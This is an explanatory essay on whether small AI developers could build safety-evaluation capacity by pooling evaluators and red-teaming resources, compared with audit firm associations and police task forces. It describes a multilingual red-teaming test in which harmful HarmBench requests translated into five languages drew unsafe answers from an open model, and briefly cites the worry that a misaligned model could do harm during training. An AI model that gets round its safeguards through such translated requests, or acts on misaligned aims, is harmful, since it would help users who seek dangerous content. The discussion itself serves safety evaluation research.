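# Whether small organisations gain safety evaluation capacity by pooling staff and red-teaming resources

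## What small AI developers lack and what pooling means

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI system can do, or tends to do, something harmful, such as helping a user make a biological weapon, breaking into a computer network or encouraging self-harm. In red-teaming, people or programs act as adversaries to find a system's flaws. The largest AI companies employ whole teams for this work. A small AI developer, meaning a company or non-profit that builds or adapts AI models, has few or no full-time safety evaluators. One proposed remedy is pooling, in which separate organisations share evaluators, tools, facilities or the cost of a common tester.

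Whether pooling helps depends on how capacity is defined. Here it means the ability to carry out competent evaluations when a developer needs them. It can be measured by inputs (the staff and tools a developer has), outputs (the tests it completes) or results (the flaws it finds and fixes). *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) reports that Microsoft's testers red-teamed more than 100 products. That is a large output, but it doesn't measure how much safer the products became.

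People use the word "red-teaming" to mean different things. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, drew on a workshop where testers from universities, government and industry acknowledged that their field has no agreed best practices. Some people use the word for any attempt to find out what a model can do, with no adversary involved, so two developers could join a pool for "red-teaming" and expect quite different services.

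### What a serious evaluation needs

*Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), published by Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, gives the most detailed public costing of a red-teaming exercise. In its example, a fictional social media service with many child users tests whether its new chatbot will produce content that promotes eating disorders. The team has one AI specialist, one specialist in eating disorders and ten technologists. They draw up personas, write attack prompts by hand, use a language model to turn these into 10,000 variants, run them, score the answers with automatic classifiers and write a report. Ofcom estimates that this takes 143 person-days, roughly two-thirds of one person's working year, for a single category of harm. The estimate excludes computing costs and the cost of fixing any problems the team finds.

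Domain experts are the hardest expense to cut. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI hired 50 for 10 to 40 hours each at a reported rate of about $100 an hour, or between $50,000 and $200,000 in total. For Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model, Anthropic used nine biology experts and two chemistry experts on just one part of its weapons testing, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies twice a year.

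Good test sets are expensive to build. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the example of METR, a non-profit that compares AI systems with skilled humans on long tasks. Suppose METR wrote 50 new tasks of 32 hours each and had two specialists attempt every one to establish how long a human takes. That would require 50 × 32 × 2 = 3,200 hours of specialist time, which the essay estimates would cost more than a million dollars, excluding the cost of writing the tasks.

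Running the tests also takes compute, or processing power, and the cost varies widely. The price list in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives $1.57 to run Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, on DeepSeek-R1 and $197 to run it on GPT-4.5. The most expensive entry, a test of multi-step assistant work, cost $1,265 on GPT-4.5. Longer tests cost far more. *AutoformBench* (2026) reports spending $125,606 to test nine models, or about $14,000 a model. This benchmark tests mathematics rather than safety, but it also has models work through many steps on their own, as tests of autonomous hacking do. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the cost of running benchmarks has stayed level or risen even as the price of any given level of performance has dropped, and describes this as taxing for small academic groups.

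A tester also needs a secure computing environment and enough time before release. Meta ran its sensitive chemical and biological tests on an isolated computing cluster with no outside tools attached. Ofcom found that Google's red-team exercises typically last six weeks to three months. When the Future of Life Institute asked companies for the longest continuous access they had given an outside tester before release, the two answers it published were both "more than two weeks". Some evaluators think that testing in the weeks before release is too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that a misaligned model (one with aims its makers did not intend) could do harm during training or internal testing. If he is right, a small developer needs evaluators on call for months, and an occasional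 hired test is a poor substitute.

Pooling reduces some of these costs more than others. Ten developers can split the cost of building a test set, which is the same however many of them use it. But each must pay to run the test on its own model every time. Expertise falls between these two cases. Ofcom expects the cost of an exercise to fall as a team gains experience, and a team that serves many developers would gain it faster than one that tests a single model a year.

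### How wide the gap is

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index is the broadest recent comparison of published safety practices. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The risk assessment column covers dangerous-capability tests, outside testing and rewards for people who report flaws.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Answered the survey |
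|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No |

(The institute prints OpenAI's overall grade as C in its table and C+ in its text.)

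OpenAI listed nine kinds of biological and chemical testing for GPT-5.5, several of them scored against the answers of people with doctorates. For the flagship models of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, the institute's entry for such testing is "Not Mentioned". Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the institute that it had commissioned no independent outside testing before release. It also gave the only staffing figure in the survey answers, "10+" technical staff working on immediate product safety in its safety centre. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but gave no numbers.

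None of the nine companies is small in the sense used here, so their grades don't measure small developers. Alibaba is one of the largest technology companies in the world, so a lack of money can hardly explain its F for risk assessment. The same is true of xAI. The institute also concedes that it relies mainly on public information, so it has trouble distinguishing a company that tests badly from one that publishes little.

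For developers that really are small, the evidence is limited to general statements. Most AI development teams lack dedicated safety expertise, according to *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025). People able to run expert evaluations at scale work mainly for the AI labs, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), and companies that build applications on the labs' models may be "unable or unwilling" to do such testing themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that smaller organisations lack the compute, money and infrastructure to study training methods as well as the big companies can. These claims are plausible, but none of these works gives a head count or a safety budget for a small developer. Ofcom also found that no firm of any size disclosed the full cost of a red-team exercise, so the size of the shortfall is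 a guess.

Some evidence suggests that the shortfall is smaller than it looks. Ofcom thinks most firms, even small ones, could do useful red-teaming within their budgets, perhaps with one person looking at a handful of harms. Madhava Gaikwad, an independent researcher, tested a model in six languages on one laptop in about two hours. But small developers cannot improvise the resources for more demanding tests, such as virologists, secure facilities and test questions that the model has never seen.

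Developers' unwillingness to test also deserves more attention than it usually gets. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) checked 186 reports that developers published with their models for tests of matters such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. They found the developers' own reporting sparse and often superficial. In interviews, developers said they put off disclosing information such as data sources and labour conditions unless customers or regulators gave them a reason to. The study covers social impacts and not weapons or hacking, so its findings apply only partly to those risks. Still, pooling people and tools helps a developer that wants to test much more than one that doesn't.

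### Five forms of pooling

Organisations can share evaluation resources in five main ways.

- Shared tools and test sets: the British government's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) released Inspect, a platform with ready-made code for running tests, and Singapore's government offers a catalogue of tests called AI Verify.
- Seconded staff: an employer lends someone to another body for a time and keeps the post open, as when a police department lends a detective to a regional task force.
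- A common contractor: Apollo Research tested models for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.
- A joint test: several organisations plan and run one exercise together, like the cooperative public red-teaming exercises that *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* proposes and has piloted.
- A merger: two start-ups with one evaluator each could become a single company with a team of two.

A merger is the most extreme form of pooling, since no separate organisations remain to share resources. The list includes it because small organisations sometimes merge when looser arrangements don't work for them.

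Each form of pooling fills a different gap. A free test platform cuts the cost of tools but doesn't supply people who can interpret the results. Secondment supplies a person, at the lender's expense. A contractor can provide people, tools and a secure environment together, but its customers compete for its time, so a ten-person start-up should expect to wait. OpenAI, a far larger developer, reported that METR chose not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, partly because of limited capacity and partly because the two already had a longer project under way.

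### Why more testing need not find more flaws

Even if a pool provides more staff and more tests, it may find few additional flaws, because testers tend to find what they look for.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) reports a small test of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Gaikwad gave the model harmful requests from the standard HarmBench list, in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. He excluded the copyright requests, which turned out to measure whether the model could write song lyrics in a language such as Yoruba, leaving 75 requests per language. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but 35 out of 375 (9.3%) across the other five languages. Repeating the English test with ten times the staff would probably have taught a tester very little.

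The experiment has weaknesses. A program labelled the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba ones. The 375 prompts are the same 75 requests five times over, so they are not independent, and Gaikwad's significance test (p = 0.0013) overstates the strength of the result. He calls it an existence proof, which seems about right. But the pattern has appeared elsewhere. As he points out, manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, the clips that read blood oxygen through a fingertip, mostly on light-skinned people. Decades later, researchers found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen in Black patients nearly three times as often as in white patients, a fault that more readings from the original volunteers would not have exposed.

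The mix of people in a pool matters at least as much as the number. Most company red-teamers have limited knowledge of languages, law, history or ethics, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). If five such teams merged, they would get through the same list of checks faster, but automated tools already do that well. Gaikwad accepts that these tools find more flaws than human testers on standard benchmarks, at lower cost. The better argument for pooling is that it could bring in people who would notice what the list leaves out. When the social media company Snap paid outside hackers to attack its AI features, one of its safety staff was surprised that many of them knew little about AI and still got past the filters. Small groups of experts can also find subtler flaws sooner than individuals, according to *Reality Check* (2025).

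It is also hard to measure safety by counting successful attacks. Red teams usually report an attack success rate, the share of prompts that produce the harm in question. If 10 out of 100 prompts succeed, the rate is 10%. Adding 900 weak prompts that all fail lowers it to 1%, though the model is just as dangerous. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when such rates can count as measurements of safety. If a pool changes the prompts its members use, their success rates will change even if their models stay the same.

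Red-teaming also doesn't ensure that developers fix the flaws it finds. Experts told Ofcom that some firms skip repairs in their eagerness to launch. Ofcom also cites a 2023 check by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, which found OpenAI's and Google's chatbots producing false narratives at the same rate five months after the companies had reportedly strengthened their safeguards. A clean report proves little because, as CSET stresses, red-teaming cannot show that a system has no weaknesses.

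### Selection effects

Even a sound count of results can mislead if the organisations that join a pool differed from the rest beforehand. A selection effect is a difference between members and non-members that existed before joining and can pass for a benefit of joining. In symbols, for any measure of results:

observed gap between members and non-members = effect of joining + gap that would have existed anyway

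Suppose the members of a pool fix eight serious flaws per release and non-members fix three. If the members were careful companies that would have fixed seven on their own, joining the pool accounts for one of the five extra fixes. The other four are due to selection, because the companies that joined were already more careful.

The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey also have the five highest overall scores in its index. Filling in a questionnaire does not make an AI model safer. Companies that already take safety seriously are probably more willing to answer, and the answers gave the graders more evidence to credit. Taking part in the survey was also one of the 37 items they looked at.

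Comparing members with their own past removes the initial differences between members and non-members, but it doesn't separate the effect of pooling from other changes made at the same time. A start-up may join a pool in the same year that it raises money and hires its first safety engineer, in which case its results would have improved anyway. A stronger design compares how much members and similar non-members changed over the same period. It is unclear whether anyone has done this for small AI developers, or has even measured their capacity before and after they pooled. The AI studies described here report prices, grades and test scores, which are no substitute for that comparison.

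## Small audit firms that join associations

Accounting researchers have measured the work of small organisations that pooled resources, comparing it with those organisations' earlier work and with the work of similar organisations that stayed out. No such comparison exists for small AI developers. An audit firm checks whether a company's published accounts are accurate, which resembles a safety evaluation because an outsider tests somebody else's product and reports the faults. In the United States, the four largest firms, or Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers), audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the stock market, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). Smaller firms often lack the staff and specialists for complex audits, and many join an accounting association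 to get them.

### How an association works

Members of an association remain separate businesses with their own partners and clients. *Public Accounting Firm Associations, Networks, and Alliances*, a 2014 conference paper, lists what they share: specialists from other member firms, joint conferences and technical training, help when a firm is short of staff or has a client far away, and referrals. Members can also use the association's name in their marketing.

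A network is a tighter version of the same arrangement, often with a single brand and stricter quality checks. RSM, for example, put all its member firms under one name in October 2015. The trade magazine The Accountant reported that AGN International instead asked its members to drop the AGN initials so that it could remain an association. "Association" here covers both forms unless the difference matters.

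Auditing theory offers a simple account of how membership could help. For an error in a company's accounts to come out, the auditor must find it and then be willing to report it:

chance that an error comes out = chance that the auditor finds it × chance that the auditor reports it once found

If an auditor finds 60% of serious errors and reports 90% of those it finds, it reports 54% of all serious errors. Specialists and training can raise the share it finds. The share it reports depends on its independence, which suffers when one client supplies most of its fees. Li (2017), in *Audit Firm Alliances and Audit Quality*, a doctoral thesis covering 17 countries, found that the average client supplied 39% of its auditor's audit fees when the auditor never joined an association and 7% when it did. An auditor can more easily afford to lose a client that supplies 7% of its fees than one that supplies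 39%. But membership can also weaken independence. The 2014 paper found that members earned more from services other than auditing, and an auditor that sells a client other services has more to lose from a dispute over the accounts.

### Members, non-members and the Big Four

Kenneth Bills, Lauren Cunningham and Linda Myers published the main American study in 2016. They collected membership lists from the websites of the associations in two industry directories, for 2010 to 2013, and compared small firms inside and outside. The University of Arkansas' *Small, Association-Connected Firms Conduct Higher-Quality Audits* describes their three measures of quality:

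- A restatement occurs when a company has to reissue accounts that contained an error. The auditor had approved those accounts, so a restatement suggests that it missed something.
- Discretionary accruals are non-cash adjustments over which managers have some choice, such as an estimate of how many customers will never pay. Managers can use them to flatter the results, so researchers read large ones as a sign of lenient auditing.
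- An inspection deficiency is a shortcoming that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American regulator of auditors, finds when it checks a sample of a firm's audits.

Audit Analytics' *Audit Firm Membership in Associations, Networks, and Alliances*, a data company's summary of the study, reports that member firms were 48% less likely than non-members of similar size to receive a deficiency related to accounting rules and 42% less likely to receive one related to auditing standards. Their clients were 46% less likely to restate their accounts. These are relative figures. If 10 in every 100 clients of non-members restated, between five and six in every 100 clients of members would.

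Clients of association members paid roughly 26% more for their audits than clients of non-members. Some of the improvement in audit quality may come from these higher fees, since a firm that charges more can spend more hours on each audit.

Bills and Cunningham (2015) report in *How Small Audit Firm Membership in Associations, Networks, and Alliances Can Impact Audit Quality*, a summary for practitioners, that among clients of similar size, members' audits were about as good as the Big Four's and cost less. They warn that this may not hold for the Big Four's largest clients, because small firms audit nobody of that size. In 2015 Audit Analytics found that only one company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had an auditor outside the Big Four. In audits of employee benefit plans, by contrast, associations held the top four places by market share. An association evidently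 helps small firms do a lot of ordinary work well, but that does not mean it equips them for the hardest jobs.

None of the three measures is perfect. Companies restate their accounts only if somebody notices the error. The PCAOB's most serious findings mean that a firm "had not obtained sufficient appropriate audit evidence", but a firm can reach the right conclusion on too little evidence. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, judged auditors' opinions to be extraordinarily accurate, even though the PCAOB's chair had described a 46% deficiency rate as unacceptable. They estimated the harm from audit failures at about 0.025% of average annual market value.

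The inspector's strictness can also change. The share of inspected Big Four audits with a serious deficiency fell from 20% to 8% between the 2024 and 2025 inspections. A CLS Blue Sky Blog article suggests, as speculation, that a regulator under political pressure went easier on the firms. The drop came long after the 2016 study, which in any case compared firms under the same inspector. The best reason to believe the study's result is that three measures with different weaknesses all support it.

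### Following firms as they join

A selection effect may explain the finding, especially if associations turn weaker firms away. Converted from logarithms, Li's averages imply that auditors that joined an association had about 77 stock-market-listed clients, compared with about seven for those that never joined.

Bills, Cunningham and Myers tried to deal with this by matching members to non-members of similar size and by looking at firms whose membership changed, and their findings held. Ai, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) focused on changes in membership in *How Can Small International Accounting Firms Improve Audit Quality?* Using data from 24 countries, they found that audit quality improved after small firms joined an association.

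The logic of a before-and-after comparison with a control group fits in one line:

estimated effect of joining = (members after − members before) − (non-members after − non-members before)

Suppose that serious errors per 100 audits fall from 12 to 7 at firms that join an association, and from 15 to 13 at firms that don't. The rate falls by five among joiners and by two among the others, so the difference of three is attributed to joining. The joiners' lower starting rate doesn't affect this result, because each group is compared with its own earlier rate. This answers the part of the objection about members having always been better.

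Li, who co-wrote the 2025 study, had earlier used this approach in the thesis, which gives an idea of how large the effects might be. It covers 45,513 client-years (one company's accounts for one year each) between 1999 and 2015, of which 13,380 belong to clients of firms that joined. After an auditor joined, its clients' discretionary accruals fell by 0.011 relative to the control group, or about 1.1% of total assets on the usual scaling. Audit fees rose by about 24%, close to the American premium. Auditors also became slightly more willing to warn that a client might not survive the coming year, which clients dislike.

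To check whether new clients explained the improvement, Li also compared each client only with itself over time and found a larger fall in accruals, of 0.020. *Accounting Firm Association Membership and Small Audit Firm Growth* (2022) reports that members tend to win new clients, and if those clients kept better books, the members' figures would improve without any change in their auditing. Members' clients also improved relative to Big Four clients, so a general rise in standards led by the largest firms cannot explain the result.

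The method cannot rule out that something else changed when a firm joined. For example, its partners may have decided to pursue bigger clients and hired experienced staff that year. Li applied a standard statistical correction for self-selection, but it used characteristics of the client companies, such as their size and debt, and included nothing about the audit firm's ambitions, which matter most here.

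The sample also has weaknesses. Chinese companies account for 56% of the client-years in the group whose auditors joined. When Li repeated the analysis without India, the largest country in the full sample, the fee increase shrank from about 24% to 10%, while the improvement in accruals mostly remained. Li reports no similar test without China. Some of the joiners were also not small by ordinary standards. A quarter of the client-years in their group came from BDO, often described as the world's fifth-largest audit firm, although the results held when Li excluded BDO and two other large groups.

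The thesis and the published study also seem to differ on where joining helps most. Li found larger gains in countries with weaker audit regulation, which suggests an association can partly replace outside pressure. Ai and colleagues found larger gains in countries with stronger incentives for good auditing, which suggests membership works best alongside that pressure. The 2025 study covers more countries and appeared in an academic journal, so it probably deserves more weight, but the question is not settled.

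### What members used

For *A Field Study on Small Accounting Firm Membership in Associations and Networks*, Bills, Hayne and Stein (2018) interviewed 37 partners from 18 firms in nine associations. Most said that the association's resources, especially access to expertise, were critical to the quality of their audits. Membership also made their firms look more credible to clients.

How much a firm gained, and in what way, depended on the type of association. Li summarises three types from an early version of the interviews:

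- Where most members are fairly large, they value international reach, because they can call on a colleague abroad when a client has a foreign subsidiary.
- Where a few leading firms dominate, smaller members get technology, training and expert advice from them.
- Where all the members are small, they rely on one another for staff, tools and help.

In Li's data, fees and quality rose more when firms joined networks than when they joined looser associations. Both also rose more in groups with more staff per office and higher income. Closer supervision is one likely reason. When the network Nexia appointed a global technical and quality manager in 2009, he expected to spend much of his time reviewing members' work and training others to do the same. A network that lets members use its name has a reason to pay for such reviews, because one member's failure can damage the reputation of all.

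Interviews can't show that audits became more accurate, and partners who pay for membership have some reason to speak well of it. Boone, Chen and Mao (2025), in *Non-Big 6 audit firms' access to external resources through inter-organisational relationships*, used official records instead. American audit firms must report such arrangements to their regulator, the PCAOB, so the researchers could compare firms by the resources they received. Firms that gained access to audit technology had fewer inspection deficiencies and charged higher fees.

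The partners rank expertise first, while the records point to technology. Both findings could be right, because a specialist's advice may rescue one difficult audit a year, which a partner will remember, whereas a better method affects every audit and so shows up more easily in averages.

### How far this carries over to AI

An AI evaluation organisation corresponds to an audit firm, and an AI developer corresponds to the firm's client. The accounting evidence therefore applies best to small testing organisations. A red-teaming firm with a virologist and another with Swahili speakers could lend each other staff, much as audit firms do. An association of developers that have no evaluators would have nobody to lend. Those developers are more like European financial firms that pool audits of their cloud providers than like audit firms, because the financial firms are buying a check on somebody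 else.

Auditors can also easily share methods, such as a manual written in one firm, because they work to common standards. Participants in CSET's workshop acknowledged that AI testers have no agreed best practices, so an association of evaluators would have to write much of its manual before sharing it. If the manual left out a type of harm, every member might miss it.

AI evaluators have no inspector comparable to the PCAOB, which checks audit firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and other auditors of listed companies at least once every three years. It publishes more than 150 reports a year. Inspection itself seems to improve auditing. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* reports higher quality among small and midsize firms inspected annually than among those inspected every three years. The American association members thus improved on work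 that a regulator was already checking. Members of an AI testing association could do careless work for years without anybody finding out, and researchers would have no deficiency counts to help them tell whether membership had improved it.

Listed companies must have their accounts audited, so an audit firm that joins an association can charge more and still find work. But a small AI developer can usually release a model without buying an outside evaluation. If an association of AI testers raised prices by a quarter, as audit firms did, some of the developers that most need testing would probably go without it.

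## Small police agencies that join task forces

A police task force is more like a shared evaluation team, meaning a standing group of evaluators and red-teamers that works for several AI developers, than an association of small audit firms is. A police agency that joins a task force hands over some of its officers, while the staff of an audit firm that joins an association keep working for the firm.

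Ponomarenko notes in *The Small Agency Problem in American Policing* (2023) that the United States has more than 17,500 law enforcement agencies, compared with 44 in England. More than 80% of American local police departments and sheriffs' offices have 50 officers or fewer, and nearly half of those have fewer than ten. Ponomarenko attributes some of the small agencies' failures to a lack of capacity. She considers mergers highly unlikely and possibly counterproductive, which makes looser forms of sharing more important.

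### How a drug task force works

A multijurisdictional drug task force is a unit of officers from several agencies who investigate drug dealing across the area those agencies cover. Drug markets extend beyond town boundaries, where the powers of a town's police mostly end. *Collaborating to fight drug crime*, a profile of one task force in Illinois, describes officers from local, county, state and federal agencies who work undercover and use informants to buy drugs, so they can gather enough intelligence to make arrests.

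The members share staff, equipment, intelligence and legal authority, though private firms could not share legal authority so freely. Each task force has its own commander, who must reconcile the demands of the member agencies with those of residents and politicians. Most task forces are fairly small. *Evaluation of Multi-Jurisdictional Task Forces Project* (Hayeslip and Russell-Einhorn, 2002) reports a national survey in which 70% of the task forces that replied had ten or fewer member agencies.

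Federal grants help pay for the work. Under the Byrne programme, which Congress created in 1988, the federal government gives money to the states, and the states pass some of it to task forces. Nearly 40% of these state grants went to drug task forces. By 1992 the programme had created or expanded more than 1,000 task forces. In 2003 NIJ Journal, the magazine of the US Justice Department's research institute, put federal support at between $200 million and $360 million a year.

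A department with eight officers that lends one to a task force gives up an eighth of its staff. In return, it gets undercover investigations it could hardly run alone and intelligence from neighbouring towns. It also gains somebody with experience of complex cases if the officer comes back.

### More contact but no more arrests

*Multijurisdictional Drug Task Forces* (Smith, Novak and colleagues, 2000) compares Ohio agencies that belonged to a task force with agencies that did not, to find out whether membership makes a difference. It combines a survey of the agencies with data from the FBI and the census.

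Task force members reported more contact with other criminal justice agencies over a six-month period and rated the quality of drug cases higher. But membership did not predict an agency's total drug arrests or its arrests for selling drugs. The only significant predictor of drug arrests was how mixed the local population was. Smith and colleagues concluded that membership affects perceptions but does not appear to affect objective measures of output.

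Members may have given higher ratings because their cases really were better, or because they thought well of an arrangement to which they had committed officers. Prosecutors would be better judges, because they have to take the cases to court.

The result for arrests is uncertain too. A statistically insignificant result can hide a modest effect, and selection effects could have biased the comparison in either direction. If towns with serious drug problems were more likely to join, members should have made more arrests even if the task force did nothing. If short-staffed agencies were more likely to join, members might have made fewer arrests than non-members without the task force. Non-members may also have benefited, since a task force that arrests a regional supplier helps every town he supplied. That would narrow the gap between members and non-members and understate the task force's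 benefit.

A bigger problem is that arrests are a poor measure of capacity. An arrest is an output, like a completed safety test, and a count of arrests gives a teenager with a small bag of drugs the same weight as a wholesaler. An officer who would have made 40 street arrests at home might spend the year helping to catch one supplier. The home department's total would fall, even though it had gained access to investigations it couldn't do before. Arrests can also rise because more people are selling drugs. The Ohio study therefore gives little support to the claim that task forces increase capacity, but it doesn't refute it.

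### What the federal evaluators found

Hayeslip and Russell-Einhorn visited 18 task forces in six states and reached a more favourable conclusion. According to NIJ Journal's summary of their work, local agencies in a task force share information better, and their officers gain practical experience. Joint work also generally produces cases better prepared for prosecution. Most studies had overlooked these benefits.

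Officers told the evaluators they were unhappy with reports that covered only arrests and seizures. They wanted evaluators to consider changes in police tactics and effects on related crimes such as burglary. The complaint seems fair, although people usually prefer measures that make them look good. Hayeslip and Russell-Einhorn proposed measuring results through drug prices, interviews with people under arrest, and ambulance and fire service records of drug emergencies.

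Outcomes such as drug prices are hard to attribute to a task force. If prices rise in a county, the cause may be the task force, the local police, a federal operation or a supply shortage elsewhere. The Illinois Criminal Justice Information Authority's *Evaluation of Illinois Multi-Jurisdictional Drug Task Force*, which covers 19 task forces that received federal money in 2016, gives this as the reason earlier research measured only outputs such as total arrests.

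The evidence for the favourable view is thin, as the evaluators stressed. Over about a decade, fewer than a dozen studies had tried to evaluate the results of task forces properly. Of the roughly 320 task forces that answered the national survey, 11 said anyone had ever studied their impact. Almost all the past evaluations that task forces sent in were summaries of activity. The evaluators also chose states partly for their good data, so records elsewhere were probably worse.

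The visits also showed that rural task forces covered large areas and had to deal with street dealing, highway trafficking and illegal crops while running long investigations. Competing demands from members and politicians made planning harder, and some task forces set up separate units to cope.

### Small agencies and their large neighbours

A later study came closer to measuring capacity by examining the steps that small agencies take to prepare for terrorist attacks, natural disasters and other emergencies. In 2011 researchers at Southern Illinois University sent questionnaires to 810 municipal police agencies with 1 to 25 full-time officers. Burruss, Schafer and colleagues report in *Homeland Security in Small Law Enforcement Jurisdictions* (2012) that 24 no longer existed and 350 of the other 786 replied, a response rate of 44.5%. More than half of those that replied had five officers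 or fewer. The agencies that replied differed only slightly from those that didn't on 36 characteristics that the researchers could check.

On the questionnaire, each agency reported which of 13 recommended steps it had taken, such as writing a response plan, training staff and making an inventory of local threats. It also reported how often it dealt with the nearest city force of at least 250 officers. The researchers printed that force's name on each form so that agencies could not choose a different one.

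Small agencies that had more contact with their large neighbour had taken more of the 13 steps, even after the researchers allowed for agency size, grants and the risks each agency thought it faced. Distance made agencies less prepared only by reducing contact, although agencies in more rural counties were somewhat less prepared for other reasons. The finding about distance is encouraging for AI developers, who can do much of their joint work online.

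The effect of contact was modest, however. Doubling an agency's contact score was associated with roughly two-thirds of an extra step, assuming the researchers used natural logarithms. Contact was also rare. The most common kind, sharing intelligence about crime, happened once or twice a year on average, and joint emergency training hardly ever happened.

How closely an agency followed its profession, through publications, courses, associations and the practices of similar agencies, was a stronger predictor than contact with a large neighbour (0.71 against 0.30 on a common scale). A small organisation may therefore learn a good deal from published methods and professional meetings before it needs a formal partnership.

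The study has two main weaknesses. Four of the 13 steps are themselves forms of cooperation: joining an interagency task force, signing mutual aid agreements with other police, signing them with other bodies such as transit services, and sharing a radio frequency. Agencies that cooperate a lot would score well on these almost by definition. The survey was also done only once, so agencies may have been well prepared before they sought out their large neighbours.

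The researchers also did not observe how the agencies performed in an emergency. Agencies that had taken more steps were more confident that they would cope, but large emergencies are so rare that this confidence is hard to test. The agencies rated themselves highest on their partnerships with other local responders and lowest on their budgets.

### Who gains from the exchange

Large agencies have less reason to cooperate than small ones. A city force with 300 officers can send trainers, equipment and staff to a town force with five, but the town can offer little in return. Burruss and colleagues point out that the small partner therefore gains more, and they doubt such arrangements will last unless somebody evens out the incentives.

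NIJ's *Homeland Security in Small Law Enforcement Agencies* (2014), a summary for policymakers, recommends that governments fund task forces and other partnerships so that members don't bear the cost. Governments that buy equipment for large agencies could also require those agencies to share it in an emergency or pass it on to smaller agencies later.

The reasoning is plausible, but the survey went only to small agencies, so it did not measure what the large ones gave or received. It also casts some doubt on the remedy, because agencies more influenced by grants had taken fewer steps to prepare, once the researchers allowed for professional influences. Burruss and colleagues suspect this result is a quirk of the statistical model, since the simple correlation between grants and preparedness was close to zero. Grants for joint work might do better than grants in general, but the study offers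 no direct evidence of this.

Small agencies can also lose from the exchange. NIJ Journal reports that many task force officers move on to state or federal agencies, leaving their home departments short of staff. A small department may do without an officer during the assignment and then lose the officer permanently. The risk would be at least as serious for an AI start-up that lent its only safety engineer to a shared team, because the largest AI companies are also hiring safety engineers.

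### What sharing does to costs

Pooling might also save money that a small organisation could spend on more staff. The broadest evidence on this comes from New York State, where Aldag, Warner and Bel (2019), in *It depends on what you share*, surveyed 1,607 local governments in 2013, and 58% replied. For twelve services, the researchers compared the costs of governments that shared the service with the costs of those that didn't, using records from 1996 to 2016. In simplified form, their model is:

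log(cost) = a + b₁ log(population) + b₂ log(population density) + b₃ (1 if a city, otherwise 0) + b₄ (1 if the service is shared, otherwise 0)

The coefficient b₄ gives the difference that goes with sharing. For police it is −1.484, and since e to the power of −1.484 is about 0.23, places that shared policing spent about 77% less than similar places that did not. The same calculation gives these figures for the other services:

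| Service | Cost where governments shared it |
|---|---|
| Police | 77% lower |
| Libraries | 45% lower |
| Solid waste | 30% lower |
| Sewers | 28% lower |
| Roads and highways | 12% lower |
| Planning and zoning | 55% higher |
| Services for older people | 110% higher |
| Fire, ambulance, water, youth recreation, economic development | No significant difference |

The police figure, a saving of three-quarters of the budget, seems implausibly large. Local forces kept their own road patrols and formally shared mainly specialised services, such as detectives and emergency dispatch, so sharing is unlikely to have saved that much. Governments would probably also have noticed such a large saving, but only 57% of those that shared policing reported any saving.

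The lower police spending is most likely a selection effect. Villages that share detectives probably have smaller police operations than other places with the same population, and the model doesn't control for this. The survey also recorded sharing only in 2013, when the average police arrangement was already 20 years old, so the researchers could not compare costs before and after sharing began. Lower spending also doesn't show greater capacity, because a town can spend less on police by having less policing.

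Smaller studies also suggest that sharing police services may not save money. Aldag and colleagues cite research on seven Californian local governments with collaborative police contracts, where costs fell in three and rose in four. Wilson, Weiss and Grammich, who drew on case studies and a focus group, warn that savings may be hard to achieve, especially in the early years. Agencies often turn to sharing only after trying other ways to cut costs, which leaves little to save.

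The differences between services are more informative than the police figure. Aldag and colleagues argue that sharing saves money when it makes fuller use of specialised staff or equipment that would otherwise stand idle part of the time. By contrast, governments share planning and services for older people mainly to improve quality and coordination, and many small places provide very little of these services to begin with. Costs may rise because residents get more, although running the partnership may account for some of the increase.

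Partnerships formed to save money may also be less likely to last. In *Cooperation, not cost savings*, Aldag and Warner (2018) studied agreements across 29 services in New York that had lasted from one to 80 years, and found that cost savings were associated with shorter agreements. The later cost study partly conflicts with this, since the gap in police costs widened over the 20 years. In a presentation of their research, Aldag and Warner (2019) add that governments need more capacity of their own for sharing to last.

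### What AI developers could share

The New York results suggest that small AI developers could share what each would use only occasionally, such as a secure computing cluster or a biologist who can judge whether a model's answers are dangerous. Each developer could still run its own routine checks with every update, much as towns keep their own patrols.

Such a pool would probably not cut spending. Like a village with hardly any services for older people, a start-up that does almost no safety testing has little spending to cut. If the start-up joined a pool and began to test its models properly, it would spend more. The extra spending would be reasonable for finding dangerous flaws, but a pool that recruited members by promising savings would probably disappoint them.

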